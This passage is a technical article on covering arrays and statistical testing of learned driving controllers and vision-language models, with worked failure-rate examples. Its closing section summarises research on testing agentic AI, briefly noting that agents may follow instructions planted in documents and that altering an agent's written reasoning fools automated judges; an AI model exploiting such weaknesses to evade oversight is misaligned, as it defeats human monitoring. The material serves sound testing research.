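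Other dependencies are looser, such as the tendency of temperature to rise until midday and then fall. The tester can describe this pattern with a curve. An algorithm searches for the joint probabilities that stay as close as possible to the curve while keeping the marginal frequencies of temperature and time of day. A noise setting allows for unusually cold afternoons. A program can then draw abstract tests at random from the finished model and turn them into concrete ones. Wiesbrock's main example is obstacle detection by automatic trains.

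The dependencies between conditions can matter more than how often each condition occurs. If 10% of drives are foggy and 33% take place at night, foggy nights could make up anything from 0% to 10% of all drives. The share would be 3.3% if fog and night were independent, but fog often forms at night, so the true share may be higher. The tester has to find data on how often the two coincide or rely on judgement.

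The model also has to divide the ODD finely enough. Wiesbrock requires the failure rate to be about the same for all tests within a cell. The stopping rule of 9,326 tests rests on the same assumption. He admits that testers can hardly establish this in practice, and argues that any approximation of the real frequencies is better than none. But his own example contradicts that argument, because a tester who wrongly believes that nine in ten animals are cats will report 94%, which is further from the truth than the 90% from testing equal numbers of each animal.

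### Two lane keepers that change places

Suppose a tester reduces the lane keeper's domain to two kinds of weather and two kinds of lighting, which gives four cells. The tester runs two networks, A and B, on 1,000 drives each in every cell. The road, speed and other details are drawn at random from normal driving in that cell's weather and lighting.

| Condition | Share of all drives | A's failure rate | B's failure rate |
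|---|---|---|---|
| clear day | 60% | 2% | 5% |
| clear night | 30% | 4% | 7% |
| foggy day | 7% | 10% | 8% |
| foggy night | 3% | 30% | 12% |
| **All conditions, equal weights** | | **11.5%** | **8.0%** |
| **All conditions, weighted by use** | | **4.0%** | **6.0%** |

A's weighted failure rate is 0.60 × 2% + 0.30 × 4% + 0.07 × 10% + 0.03 × 30% = 4.0%. A is better in normal use, although B is better if all four conditions count equally. With 1,000 drives per cell, both differences are much too large to be due to chance. A team that chose by pass rate on evenly spread tests would pick B, which fails 50% more often on the road.

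The ranking can change with the weights only because each network fails less often than the other in some cells. If A had failed less often than B in all four cells, it would have ranked first with any weights. The tester should therefore compare the networks cell by cell before trying to estimate exact frequencies. Here A has the lower overall failure rate as long as fog makes up less than about 31% of driving, assuming the mix of day and night stays the same within clear and foggy weather. Teams in regions with 5% and 15% fog would therefore both choose A.

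Spreading the drives evenly across conditions makes the estimated failure rate in use somewhat less precise than random sampling would. After weighting, the 4,000 drives measure A's rate about as precisely as 3,450 drives drawn at random from normal use. For B, whose failures occur mostly in clear weather, they are only as precise as about 2,400 random drives. However, even spreading gives the tester 1,000 foggy-night drives for each network, while 4,000 random drives would include only about 120.

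If the tester needs only the overall failure rate, the Neyman allocation can estimate it more precisely than either method. It gives each cell a number of tests proportional to *w*<sub>*i*</sub> √(*θ*<sub>*i*</sub>(1 − *θ*<sub>*i*</sub>)). For A, that is about 1,890 drives on clear days, 1,330 on clear nights, 470 on foggy days and 310 on foggy nights. These 4,000 drives estimate the overall rate as precisely as roughly 4,900 random ones. The tester first needs a pilot run to estimate the failure rate in each cell.

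*DeepSample* (2024) compares sampling methods for estimating a neural network's accuracy in operation. Some of them select inputs with unequal probabilities. If the tester knows those probabilities, weighting each result by the inverse of its probability removes the resulting bias. *DeepSample* distinguishes these methods from heuristics that group similar inputs and pick representatives, which do not guarantee an unbiased estimate. A covering array from an ordinary generator does not guarantee one either, because the probability that a given cell will appear in it is usually unknown.

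### Conditions without a test

Weighting requires test results for every combination of conditions that occurs in the ODD with non-negligible probability, a requirement Wiesbrock states for converting combinatorial results. If nobody had tested A on foggy nights, the other three cells would contribute 3.1 percentage points to its failure rate. Foggy nights could add anything from zero to three points, so the failure rate would lie between 3.1% and 6.1%.

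That range is usually too wide to be useful for a real covering array, which leaves most cells empty and is no more likely to test common cells than rare ones.

The tester can merge cells to avoid empty ones. In the nine-row array, every combination of weather and lighting occurs exactly once, so the tester could weight the nine results by how often each combination occurs in use. But the only foggy-night test has a gentle curve and low speed, and it would have to represent all foggy nights. If the network fails only in fast driving on foggy nights, the weighted estimate will miss those failures.

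Using several randomised arrays reduces this problem, because the foggy-night tests then have different curves and speeds. But the arrays still include low, medium and high speed equally often. Merging cells corrects for the frequencies of weather and lighting but not for those of the other factors.

### Finding failures that matter

Defenders of covering arrays usually say that the arrays are meant to find failures and that nobody should read their pass rate as a measure of reliability. Kuhn and colleagues, for example, describe applications that run for months without trouble until new customers bring an unusual combination of values, and they recommend combinatorial tests to find such failures early. It helps here that the array contains more rare combinations than normal use does.

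Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, largely accept this division of labour. They find that testing a vehicle in selected scenarios is better suited to debugging, and testing it over many miles of ordinary driving is better suited to deciding whether it is ready. In their view, even 100% coverage leaves the remaining risk unknown. One of them, Chih-Hong Cheng, had earlier helped to develop projection coverage.

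But the defence does not make frequencies irrelevant, because some failures are more worth finding than others. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of IBM software in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure on average once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing them would hardly have improved the software for any one user. (A fleet of 5,000 cars in constant use would meet each such failure about once a year, so the comparison is less reassuring for vehicles.)

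Zhao and colleagues also calculate which kind of testing leaves the lower failure rate after engineers fix the faults it reveals. Suppose a lane keeper has two faults. One makes it fail on 30% of foggy-night drives, and the other on 5% of clear-day drives. The tester can run 40 drives, and either samples them from normal use or runs ten in each of the four combinations of weather and time of day.

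| Fault | Share of all drives that fail | Chance that 40 drives from normal use miss it | Chance that ten drives per condition miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| foggy nights | 0.9% | 70% | 3% |
| clear days | 3.0% | 30% | 60% |

The evenly spread drives find more faults (1.4 on average, compared with 1.0) but leave a higher failure rate (1.8%, compared with 1.5%) because they more often miss the common fault. Like the analysis by Frankl and colleagues, the calculation assumes that every fix works and causes no new failures. In general, Zhao and colleagues find that even spreading works better for a fault in a single condition if that condition makes up much less than its equal share of use, which is a quarter here, and that ordinary driving works better if it makes up much more.

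### Rare but dangerous conditions

A failure rate gives the same weight to a car that drifts over a line on an empty road as to one that hits a pedestrian. Frankl and colleagues mention in a footnote that their analysis leaves out the consequences of failures, which can vary greatly. A tester can include them by multiplying each cell's contribution by the harm of a typical failure there.

Differences in harm can reverse the order of the two lane keepers again. If a failure on a foggy night does more than about five times as much harm as a failure in the other conditions, B is the safer network, even though it fails more often overall. But this does not justify equal weights, because a rare condition can also be harmless, and an array gives it as many tests as a dangerous one.

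An average can also hide a high failure rate for one group of people. In Wiesbrock's example, a system for detecting people on railway tracks must miss no more than one person in 100 million. It misses people with light skin once in ten billion cases and people with dark skin twice in 100 million. If both groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, so the system roughly meets the requirement while failing one group 200 times as often as the other. He proposes setting the limit for each group separately and testing each one with enough cases. For such requirements, spreading the tests evenly over the groups is the right choice, however common each group is.

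### When nobody knows the frequencies

Another objection to weighting is that the operational profile is hard to know. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) describes the exact profile as difficult or impossible to know before a program's release, and gives an example in which a test plan based on the wrong profile led to much lower reliability than the best plan. It recommends choosing a plan that does reasonably well under many profiles. Zhao and colleagues add that a vehicle's profile changes over time, for instance because of new roads and roadworks.

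Records from actual use help but may be misleading. If drivers switch the lane keeper off in fog, its logs will contain few foggy drives. Drivers might leave a better version on, and foggy drives would then make up a larger share of its use than they did in the logs.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which assesses groups of cooperating language models, works with a range of profiles instead of a single one. It uses a method called the imprecise Dirichlet model. If *m* of the *M* recorded uses fall in a condition, the method puts the condition's expected share between

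*m*/(*M* + *s*) and (*m* + *s*)/(*M* + *s*),

where *s* expresses how cautious the assessor wants to be. With *s* = 2, a log of 20 drives without a foggy night gives a range from 0% to 9%. A log of 2,000 drives with 60 foggy nights gives 3.0% to 3.1%. The range does not allow for logs that are unrepresentative, such as those of the drivers who switch off in fog.

The tester can then calculate the failure rates across the range of plausible profiles. If A fails less often than B throughout that range, the uncertainty does not affect the choice. If the order changes, the tester needs better data on how often the conditions that decide the order occur, and more drives in the conditions already tested may not help.

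Even with the right weights, simulated drives estimate how often the controller would fail in the simulator, which may differ from how often it would fail on the road. Zhao and colleagues propose checking the simulated estimate against a limited number of real drives. In their invented example, a vehicle has near misses in 17 of 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and in 45 of 2,000 comparable simulated ones (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two estimates agree to within two percentage points. The data give only about 83% confidence, so the simulator fails the check.

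The check works poorly when failures are rare. A vehicle that fails once in 10,000 scenarios will probably complete 500 road scenarios without failing, and so would one that is five times safer. A simulator's results could therefore match the road results even if its failure rate were wrong by a factor of five.

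## What failures do the tests miss?

A covering array can cover an intermittent failure without triggering it. It can miss other failures for five reasons, and raising the strength *t* fixes only the first. The table gives an example of each reason for the lane-keeping network.

| Why the tests miss the failure | Example | Does a higher *t* help? |
|---|---|---|
| It needs more than *t* factors | The network fails only at high speed on foggy nights, and the array covers only pairs | Yes |
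| It lies inside a range that the tester treated as one value | The network fails in thin fog, and every "fog" test has thick fog | No |
| It depends on a factor nobody listed | The network fails on wet roads, and no factor describes the surface | No |
| It depends on order or timing | The network fails if the car enters fog just after leaving a tunnel | No |
| The simulator differs from the world | The network fails in the glare of real headlights, which the simulator draws too weakly | No |

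### Failures that need more factors

In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured the first gap by running every combination and then checking what smaller sets of tests would have missed. The models they tested answer questions about photographs and are not controllers, but the same check works for any system where running every combination is practical.

The researchers changed each photograph in five ways, such as blurring it, and each question in five ways, such as adding typing errors. Each change had four strengths, which gave 20 altered versions of the photograph and 20 of the question, or 400 combinations. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly in the original form and in all 40 tests that changed only the photograph or only the question.

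Qwen2.5-VL failed 29% of these questions in at least one combination of changes, and Qwen3-VL failed 26%, although fewer than 0.6% of the individual answers were wrong. Even among the questions that also passed all 25 combinations of full-strength changes, 14% failed in another combination for Qwen2.5-VL and 11% for Qwen3-VL.

The next table shows what share of the affected questions a tester would find with 25 joint tests per question.

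| How the tester picks the 25 tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations that other models failed most often | 80% | 80% |

The array's four factors are the two kinds of change and the strength of each. It did better than random selection but worse than starting with the strongest changes.

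For most of the affected questions, no combination of values for just two factors was enough to guarantee a failure. If some pair of values always made a model fail on a question, every pairwise array would find that question. But the least successful of the 64 arrays found only 41% of the affected questions for Qwen2.5-VL and 47% for Qwen3-VL, so at least 59% and 53% had no such pair. The number of failures is also consistent with this, since an affected question failed in about seven of the 400 combinations on average, while any pair of values occurs in at least 16.

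Testing at a higher strength would find more of these failures, but three-way coverage takes at least 100 tests per question, and four-way coverage takes all 400.

Chance explains little of the gap, because about 90% of the failures recurred when Wan and Wang reran them. But some failures may depend on a factor that isn't on the list. New typing errors were drawn at random for each strength, so a question could fail at strength three because of which word was misspelled, and pass at strength four.

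### A stunt controller tested in every cell

In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) ran a similar check on a learned controller that performs a J-turn, in which a car drives backwards, spins 180 degrees and continues forwards. The controller follows a schedule of five phases, with a fixed command for each phase and rules for when to switch. It had succeeded in 90% of simulated runs on dry asphalt, all from the same starting state.

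The new tests had six factors:

- weather (four values)
- the wait between placing the car in the simulator and starting the manoeuvre (four)
- the reverse speed at which the car begins to turn (four)
- the change of heading at which it begins to counter-steer (three)
- day or night (two)
- how long the run continued afterwards (three)

The researchers ran each of the 1,152 cells once. A run passed if the car turned 180 degrees, give or take 10, and had stopped spinning and sliding by the end. Only 195 runs (16.9%) passed.

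The drop from 90% to 17% overstates how badly the controller handles new conditions. The turning speed and the counter-steering heading are settings in the controller's own schedule, so many cells tested a badly adjusted version of it. But even with the best pair of these settings, the controller passed only 56% of runs.

The results also depended on the oracle, the rule for deciding whether a run passed. The test software's built-in score allowed an error of 25 degrees and kept measuring after the controller had handed back control. One pair of settings did best on this score, with 54% success, but every run with that pair failed under the stricter rule because the car completed its turn only by coasting after the handover.

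Chandra Shekar and colleagues then used the complete results to find out how much an adaptive search would have discovered with fewer runs. The search is not a covering array. It uses the results of earlier runs to choose later ones, and it does not try to include every pair of values. It has four stages:

1. It runs every combination of the lowest and highest values in each kind of weather (128 runs).
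2. If two runs differ in one factor and only one of them passes, it tries the value halfway between, until it has located the boundary (60 runs).
3. It tries the central values of all factors and refines the search around them (32 runs).
4. It runs every untested neighbour of each acceptable cell (411 runs).

The search used 631 runs, or 54.8% of the full grid, and found 181 of the 195 acceptable cells. The other 14 lay in two small safe regions, where the car began to turn at 14 or 18 metres per second and to counter-steer at 75 degrees. All 68 cells that the search had tried with these settings failed.

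By then it had tested every value of every factor, but not every pair of values. It never combined a turning speed of 18 metres per second with a heading of 90 degrees, because the neighbouring headings had both failed. A pairwise array would have included that pair, but it would probably also have missed the two safe regions, because only 12 of 96 cells were acceptable in one and 2 of 96 in the other.

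### Does the interaction rule hold for trained models?

The interaction rule comes from records of ordinary software, in which NIST (2016) knew of no failure that took more than six factors to trigger. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) suggested using the failure history of similar systems to choose how many factors to test in combination. For example, if no past failure had needed more than four factors, testers might cover all five-way combinations. Nobody seems to have compiled such a history for learned controllers.

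The stunt controller's results fit the rule fairly well. All 288 runs with the shortest wait failed, a pattern that involves only one factor. Six of the twelve pairs of turning speed and counter-steering heading failed in every run, which involves two factors. Together, these patterns account for 720 of the 957 failed runs, or 75%. The shortest wait was only half a second, and the car's suspension was probably still settling after the simulator placed it on the road. Without the half-second runs, the six pairs account for 65% of the remaining failures.

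The picture models fit this pattern less well, since two factors explain fewer than half of the affected questions. Neither percentage is directly comparable with the figures for ordinary software, which count separate reported failures rather than cells or questions. The two studies also had only six and four factors, so they cannot show whether failures in trained models ever depend on more than six.

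*TestifAI* gives more support to the rule, but for average accuracy. The method measures a classifier's accuracy under one or two disturbances, such as blur and low contrast, and predicts its accuracy under three or four. If disturbances acted independently, their effects would multiply, so a model with 100% accuracy undisturbed and 90%, 80% and 70% under three disturbances applied separately would be right in 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% of cases under all three.

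Disturbances often affect each other, so the method fits a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to the results of the simpler tests. For three disturbances with five strengths each, the model uses the results of 91 tests to predict those of the other 125. The error in average accuracy was below 7% over the whole range of tests, but it reached 11 percentage points for the most severe group, which contained only combinations of three disturbances that the model had not seen.

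These findings are compatible with those of Wan and Wang. A tester may be able to predict how often a model fails under three disturbances but not which inputs it will get wrong. The interaction rule therefore seems more reliable for estimating average performance than for catching every failure. *TestifAI* recommends adding a modest number of three-way tests when testers suspect higher-order effects.

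### Failures inside a range

A tester who divides fog into "none", "thin" and "thick" still has to pick a density for each test. A higher *t* combines the chosen densities with more conditions but adds no new densities. Drawing a new density for every test helps, although some densities will always remain untested.

Testers often choose the hardest value in a range, but this can miss failures because a controller that passes a hard test may still fail an easier one. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) tested eight autopilots, four of which used a neural network to drive end to end. The car had to merge, change lanes or cross an intersection, and the researchers made each task easier by moving the other vehicles further away. All four end-to-end autopilots failed some easier cases after passing harder ones, in 1.7% to 7.3% of tests in the affected scenarios.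 Of the four autopilots built from separate modules, only Apollo did so.

*Formal verification* calculates a guarantee for every input in a mathematically defined set, rather than running selected inputs. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, applied it to small steering networks on two simulated roads, a highway and an urban arterial. On each road, they trained one network only in clear conditions and another on a mixture of clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. Every network then drove three laps in each condition. A lap failed if any part of the car left its lane, which happened when the car strayed more than 0.67 metres from the lane's centre.

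For the verification, the simulator drew the same view of the road twice, for example once in clear conditions and once in fog. Blending the two images gives a continuous range,

*x*(*s*) = *x*<sub>clear</sub> + *s* × (*x*<sub>fog</sub> − *x*<sub>clear</sub>),

where *s* runs from 0 (clear) to 1 (full fog). The verifier follows this range through the layers of the network and calculates limits that the steering angle cannot exceed. The limits are usually wider than the true range of angles, so the researchers divided *s* into 16 intervals to tighten them.

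A network was certified if the disturbance could not shift its average steering along the road by more than 0.84 degrees. A constant error of that size would take the vehicle to the edge of its lane in 1.85 seconds.

Driving and verification agreed in 10 of the 12 cases that had a disturbance to verify, which excludes clear conditions. All six highway cases agreed, but the researchers had chosen the 1.85 seconds to fit the highway drives, so the arterial road was the fairer test. On that road, the network with mixed training drove safely in fog and at night, but the verifier did not certify it. The network's average steering exceeded the limit only if the strength of the disturbance changed along the road in an especially unfavourable pattern, which no lap had tested.

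A certificate only limits how far fog can change a network's steering from its steering in clear conditions. It does not show that the steering in clear conditions was right. Errors to the left and right can also cancel out in the average.

The evidence for failures between tests comes from the arterial network trained only in clear conditions. The table gives the shift in its steering as a multiple of the permitted limit.

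| Condition | Shift at full strength | Largest shift at any one strength | Strength at which it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.69 | 1.01 | 0.41 |
| Low sun | 0.37 | 1.87 | 0.60 |

A calculation done only at full strength would have certified the network in both full fog and low sun. The driving tests did catch the problem, because the car left its lane on every lap in both conditions.

Ghalan and colleagues attribute these failures to the larger shifts at intermediate strengths, but that cannot be the whole explanation, since the laps used full strength throughout. The car may instead have drifted to positions where its camera images no longer matched the recorded ones. The failures between tests are still predictions, because the researchers have not yet driven the networks at the intermediate strengths, and a blend of a clear and a foggy image may not look like thin fog.

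### Factors nobody listed

Li, Sifakis and colleagues also give an example of a factor a tester could easily omit. The end-to-end autopilot LMDrive merged safely ahead of a vehicle that was 35 metres from the merging point. When they added a second vehicle ten metres behind the first, LMDrive waited for both to pass. The second vehicle should have made no difference, so a tester might list the distance of the nearest vehicle but not the number of vehicles behind it. In this case the error only made LMDrive too cautious.

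Tests can also miss failures that depend on a factor nobody thought to include. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that most scenario tests place one automated vehicle in prearranged traffic, so they miss dangerous behaviour that arises when several automated vehicles react to one another. Once testers notice such a factor, they can add it to the array. Until then, it may keep the same value in every test, even if the array covers every combination of the listed factors.

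An unlisted factor can also change with a listed one. The stunt controller passed 4.9% of its runs in fog, compared with 20.1% in clear weather and 22.6% in rain, although the road was more slippery in rain. But in the foggy runs, the car was already rolling at 0.49 metres per second when the manoeuvre began. Initial speed was not a listed factor and differed only in fog, so no analysis of the 1,152 runs can separate its effect from that of the fog.

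### Order and timing

A row of an ordinary covering array specifies which conditions a test contains but not their order. Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues (2012) introduced the *sequence covering array* in *Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing* to cover order as well. Each row lists the same events in a different order, and every possible order of any *t* events appears in at least one row, possibly with other events in between.

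The lane keeper might meet a fog bank, a tunnel, a sharp curve and worn lane markings on a single drive. Two drives are enough to test every pair of these events in both orders, because the second can reverse the first. Testing every order of any three events takes at least six drives, because three events have six possible orders and each drive contains only one of them.

*Ordered t-way Combinations for Testing State-based Systems* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2023) extends the idea from single events to combinations of input values. NIST recommends such measures for systems whose response depends on their current state as well as their input, such as a network connection that may be open, half open or closed.

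Driving software can depend on its past in less obvious ways. Li, Sifakis and colleagues tested whether an autopilot that brakes safely from one speed also brakes safely when it starts at a lower speed that it passed through while slowing down. Seven of the eight autopilots braked inconsistently. Apollo, for example, needed 26 metres more to stop from 27.5 metres per second when it started at that speed than when it had started at 30 and slowed to 27.5.

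This can cause a crash, as happened with the CARLA simulator's autopilot. In one run, the autopilot crossed an intersection safely ahead of another vehicle. When the researchers restarted it from a point on that run, with both vehicles at the same positions and speeds as before, it accelerated less and collided.

A sequence covering array might miss such a failure because it fixes the order of events but not the time between them. The tester can add timing as a factor, such as the number of seconds between leaving the tunnel and entering the fog. The tester must then divide those seconds into ranges, and the tests could again miss a failure inside a range.

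### Differences between the simulator and the world

Running more combinations in the same simulator repeats the simulator's errors. Chandra Shekar and colleagues looked for such errors by performing two J-turns with a real car in conditions where the simulation predicted success.

| Measurement | First real run | Second real run | Average accepted simulated run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of heading | 179.3° | 170.7° | 181.6° |
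| Peak sideways acceleration (m/s²) | 1.6 | 4.9 | 17.0 |
| Peak roll of the car body | 2.6° | 1.9° | 0.25° |

The simulator predicted the car's turn well but not the forces on it. The real car drove more slowly, which explains part of the difference in acceleration. The lower speed does not explain why the real car's body rolled about ten times as far with much less sideways acceleration. In other simulated runs, the acceleration reached 4.9 times that of gravity, which no tyre can produce on asphalt. The researchers suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff.

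A tester who used this simulator to check whether the car might roll over could therefore miss a real danger. Two successful runs are also weak evidence of how many failures the simulator misses, because the researchers chose conditions they expected to be safe. Measuring how many it misses would require real runs near the predicted boundary between success and failure, and those runs are more dangerous.

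### Adding search and verification

Search and formal verification help with different gaps. A search runs more tests near conditions that seem dangerous, as Sim-ATAV did around the rows of its array that came closest to a collision. It can find failures between the chosen values or in combinations that the array omits.

*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) evaluates Foresee, a method that predicts where a driving system is likely to misbehave and concentrates the simulations there. Across two driving systems, Foresee found failures at a rate 129% higher than random testing did. The gain varied widely between the systems, from 37% for one to 187% for the other.

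Coverage gives a search varied starting points. Without them, the search may keep finding versions of the same failure, or stop sampling a region because the first few runs there all had the same result, as the stunt search did.

Results from earlier models can also guide the search. In M3-Test, running tests in an order based on other models' failures found about 70% of the affected Qwen questions with ten tests per question, while starting with the strongest changes found about 30%. Wan and Wang estimate that collecting the other models' results takes 327,000 to 420,000 model calls, compared with 10,000 to 13,000 to test a new model on 300 questions. The method therefore makes most sense for a team that already has complete results from previous versions.

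Verification adds a guarantee for every value in a range. On the arterial road, Ghalan and colleagues let the strength of the disturbance vary independently at 133 points. Testing just ten strengths at each point would require 10¹³³ combinations, but each verification calculation took only a few minutes on one graphics processor.

The guarantee covers only the images in the defined set. The verifier requires access to the network's weights. The networks in this study were small, with about 5,000 to 102,000 neurons. The researchers verified one kind of disturbance at a time, and they left out rain because the simulator draws it partly at random.

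For the lane keeper, a team could start with a covering array and then search around the drives that came closest to leaving the lane. For each combination of lighting and curvature, it could verify the controller across the whole range from clear air to thick fog, then run a simulated drive at any fog density where the verifier finds a large steering error. This would help find failures that depend on many factors and failures that occur between the tested values of a range. It would not reveal a missing factor or a fault in the simulator, because the search and the verifier both rely on the tester's list of conditions and the simulator's images.

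### Systems whose conditions cannot be listed

All these methods need a description of the conditions in which the system will work. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, consider systems for which testers cannot write a complete one. These are AI agents that pursue a goal over many steps, choose their own sources of information, use software tools and remember earlier work. After reviewing 240 documented testing practices, the researchers identified three reasons why the usual lists break down:

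- **Inputs:** An agent decides during the test which documents and databases to consult. If it consults different sources in fog than in clear weather, the tester cannot tell whether the weather or the sources changed the outcome. A document may even contain instructions that the agent follows.
- **Behaviour:** Actions that look alike can have very different consequences. In one invented example, an agent proposes two transfers of military units. The first moves a maintenance team, while the second leaves the main force unprotected just before an operation. A tester who classed both as "reassign a unit" might test only the first.
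- **Tools:** Developers or the agent itself may add tools and further agents after testing. Each addition creates new combinations, and the earlier coverage figure no longer describes the system in use.

A *t*-way coverage percentage cannot be calculated without a complete list of factors and values, because the total number of combinations is not fixed. Richard and colleagues conclude that existing methods cannot support broad claims about a system that lacks such a list, but may support narrower ones.

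The first option is to limit the agent to a stated role and set of conditions, much as an ODD does for a vehicle. A tester could then build a covering array from the kinds of task, the available tools and the agent's permissions, and report coverage of that list only. But military conditions are harder to list than road conditions, partly because an opponent may deliberately create new ones.

Testers can also judge the whole sequence of an agent's actions, which may reveal an unsafe step even when the final answer is acceptable. Doing this by hand is slow, and automated judges are not yet reliable. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the false-positive rate of such judges by up to 90%.

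A separate program can check each action against fixed rules before the agent carries it out, for example by blocking certain commands unless a person has approved them. This check works even in situations that nobody tested, but it stops only actions that someone has written a rule against.
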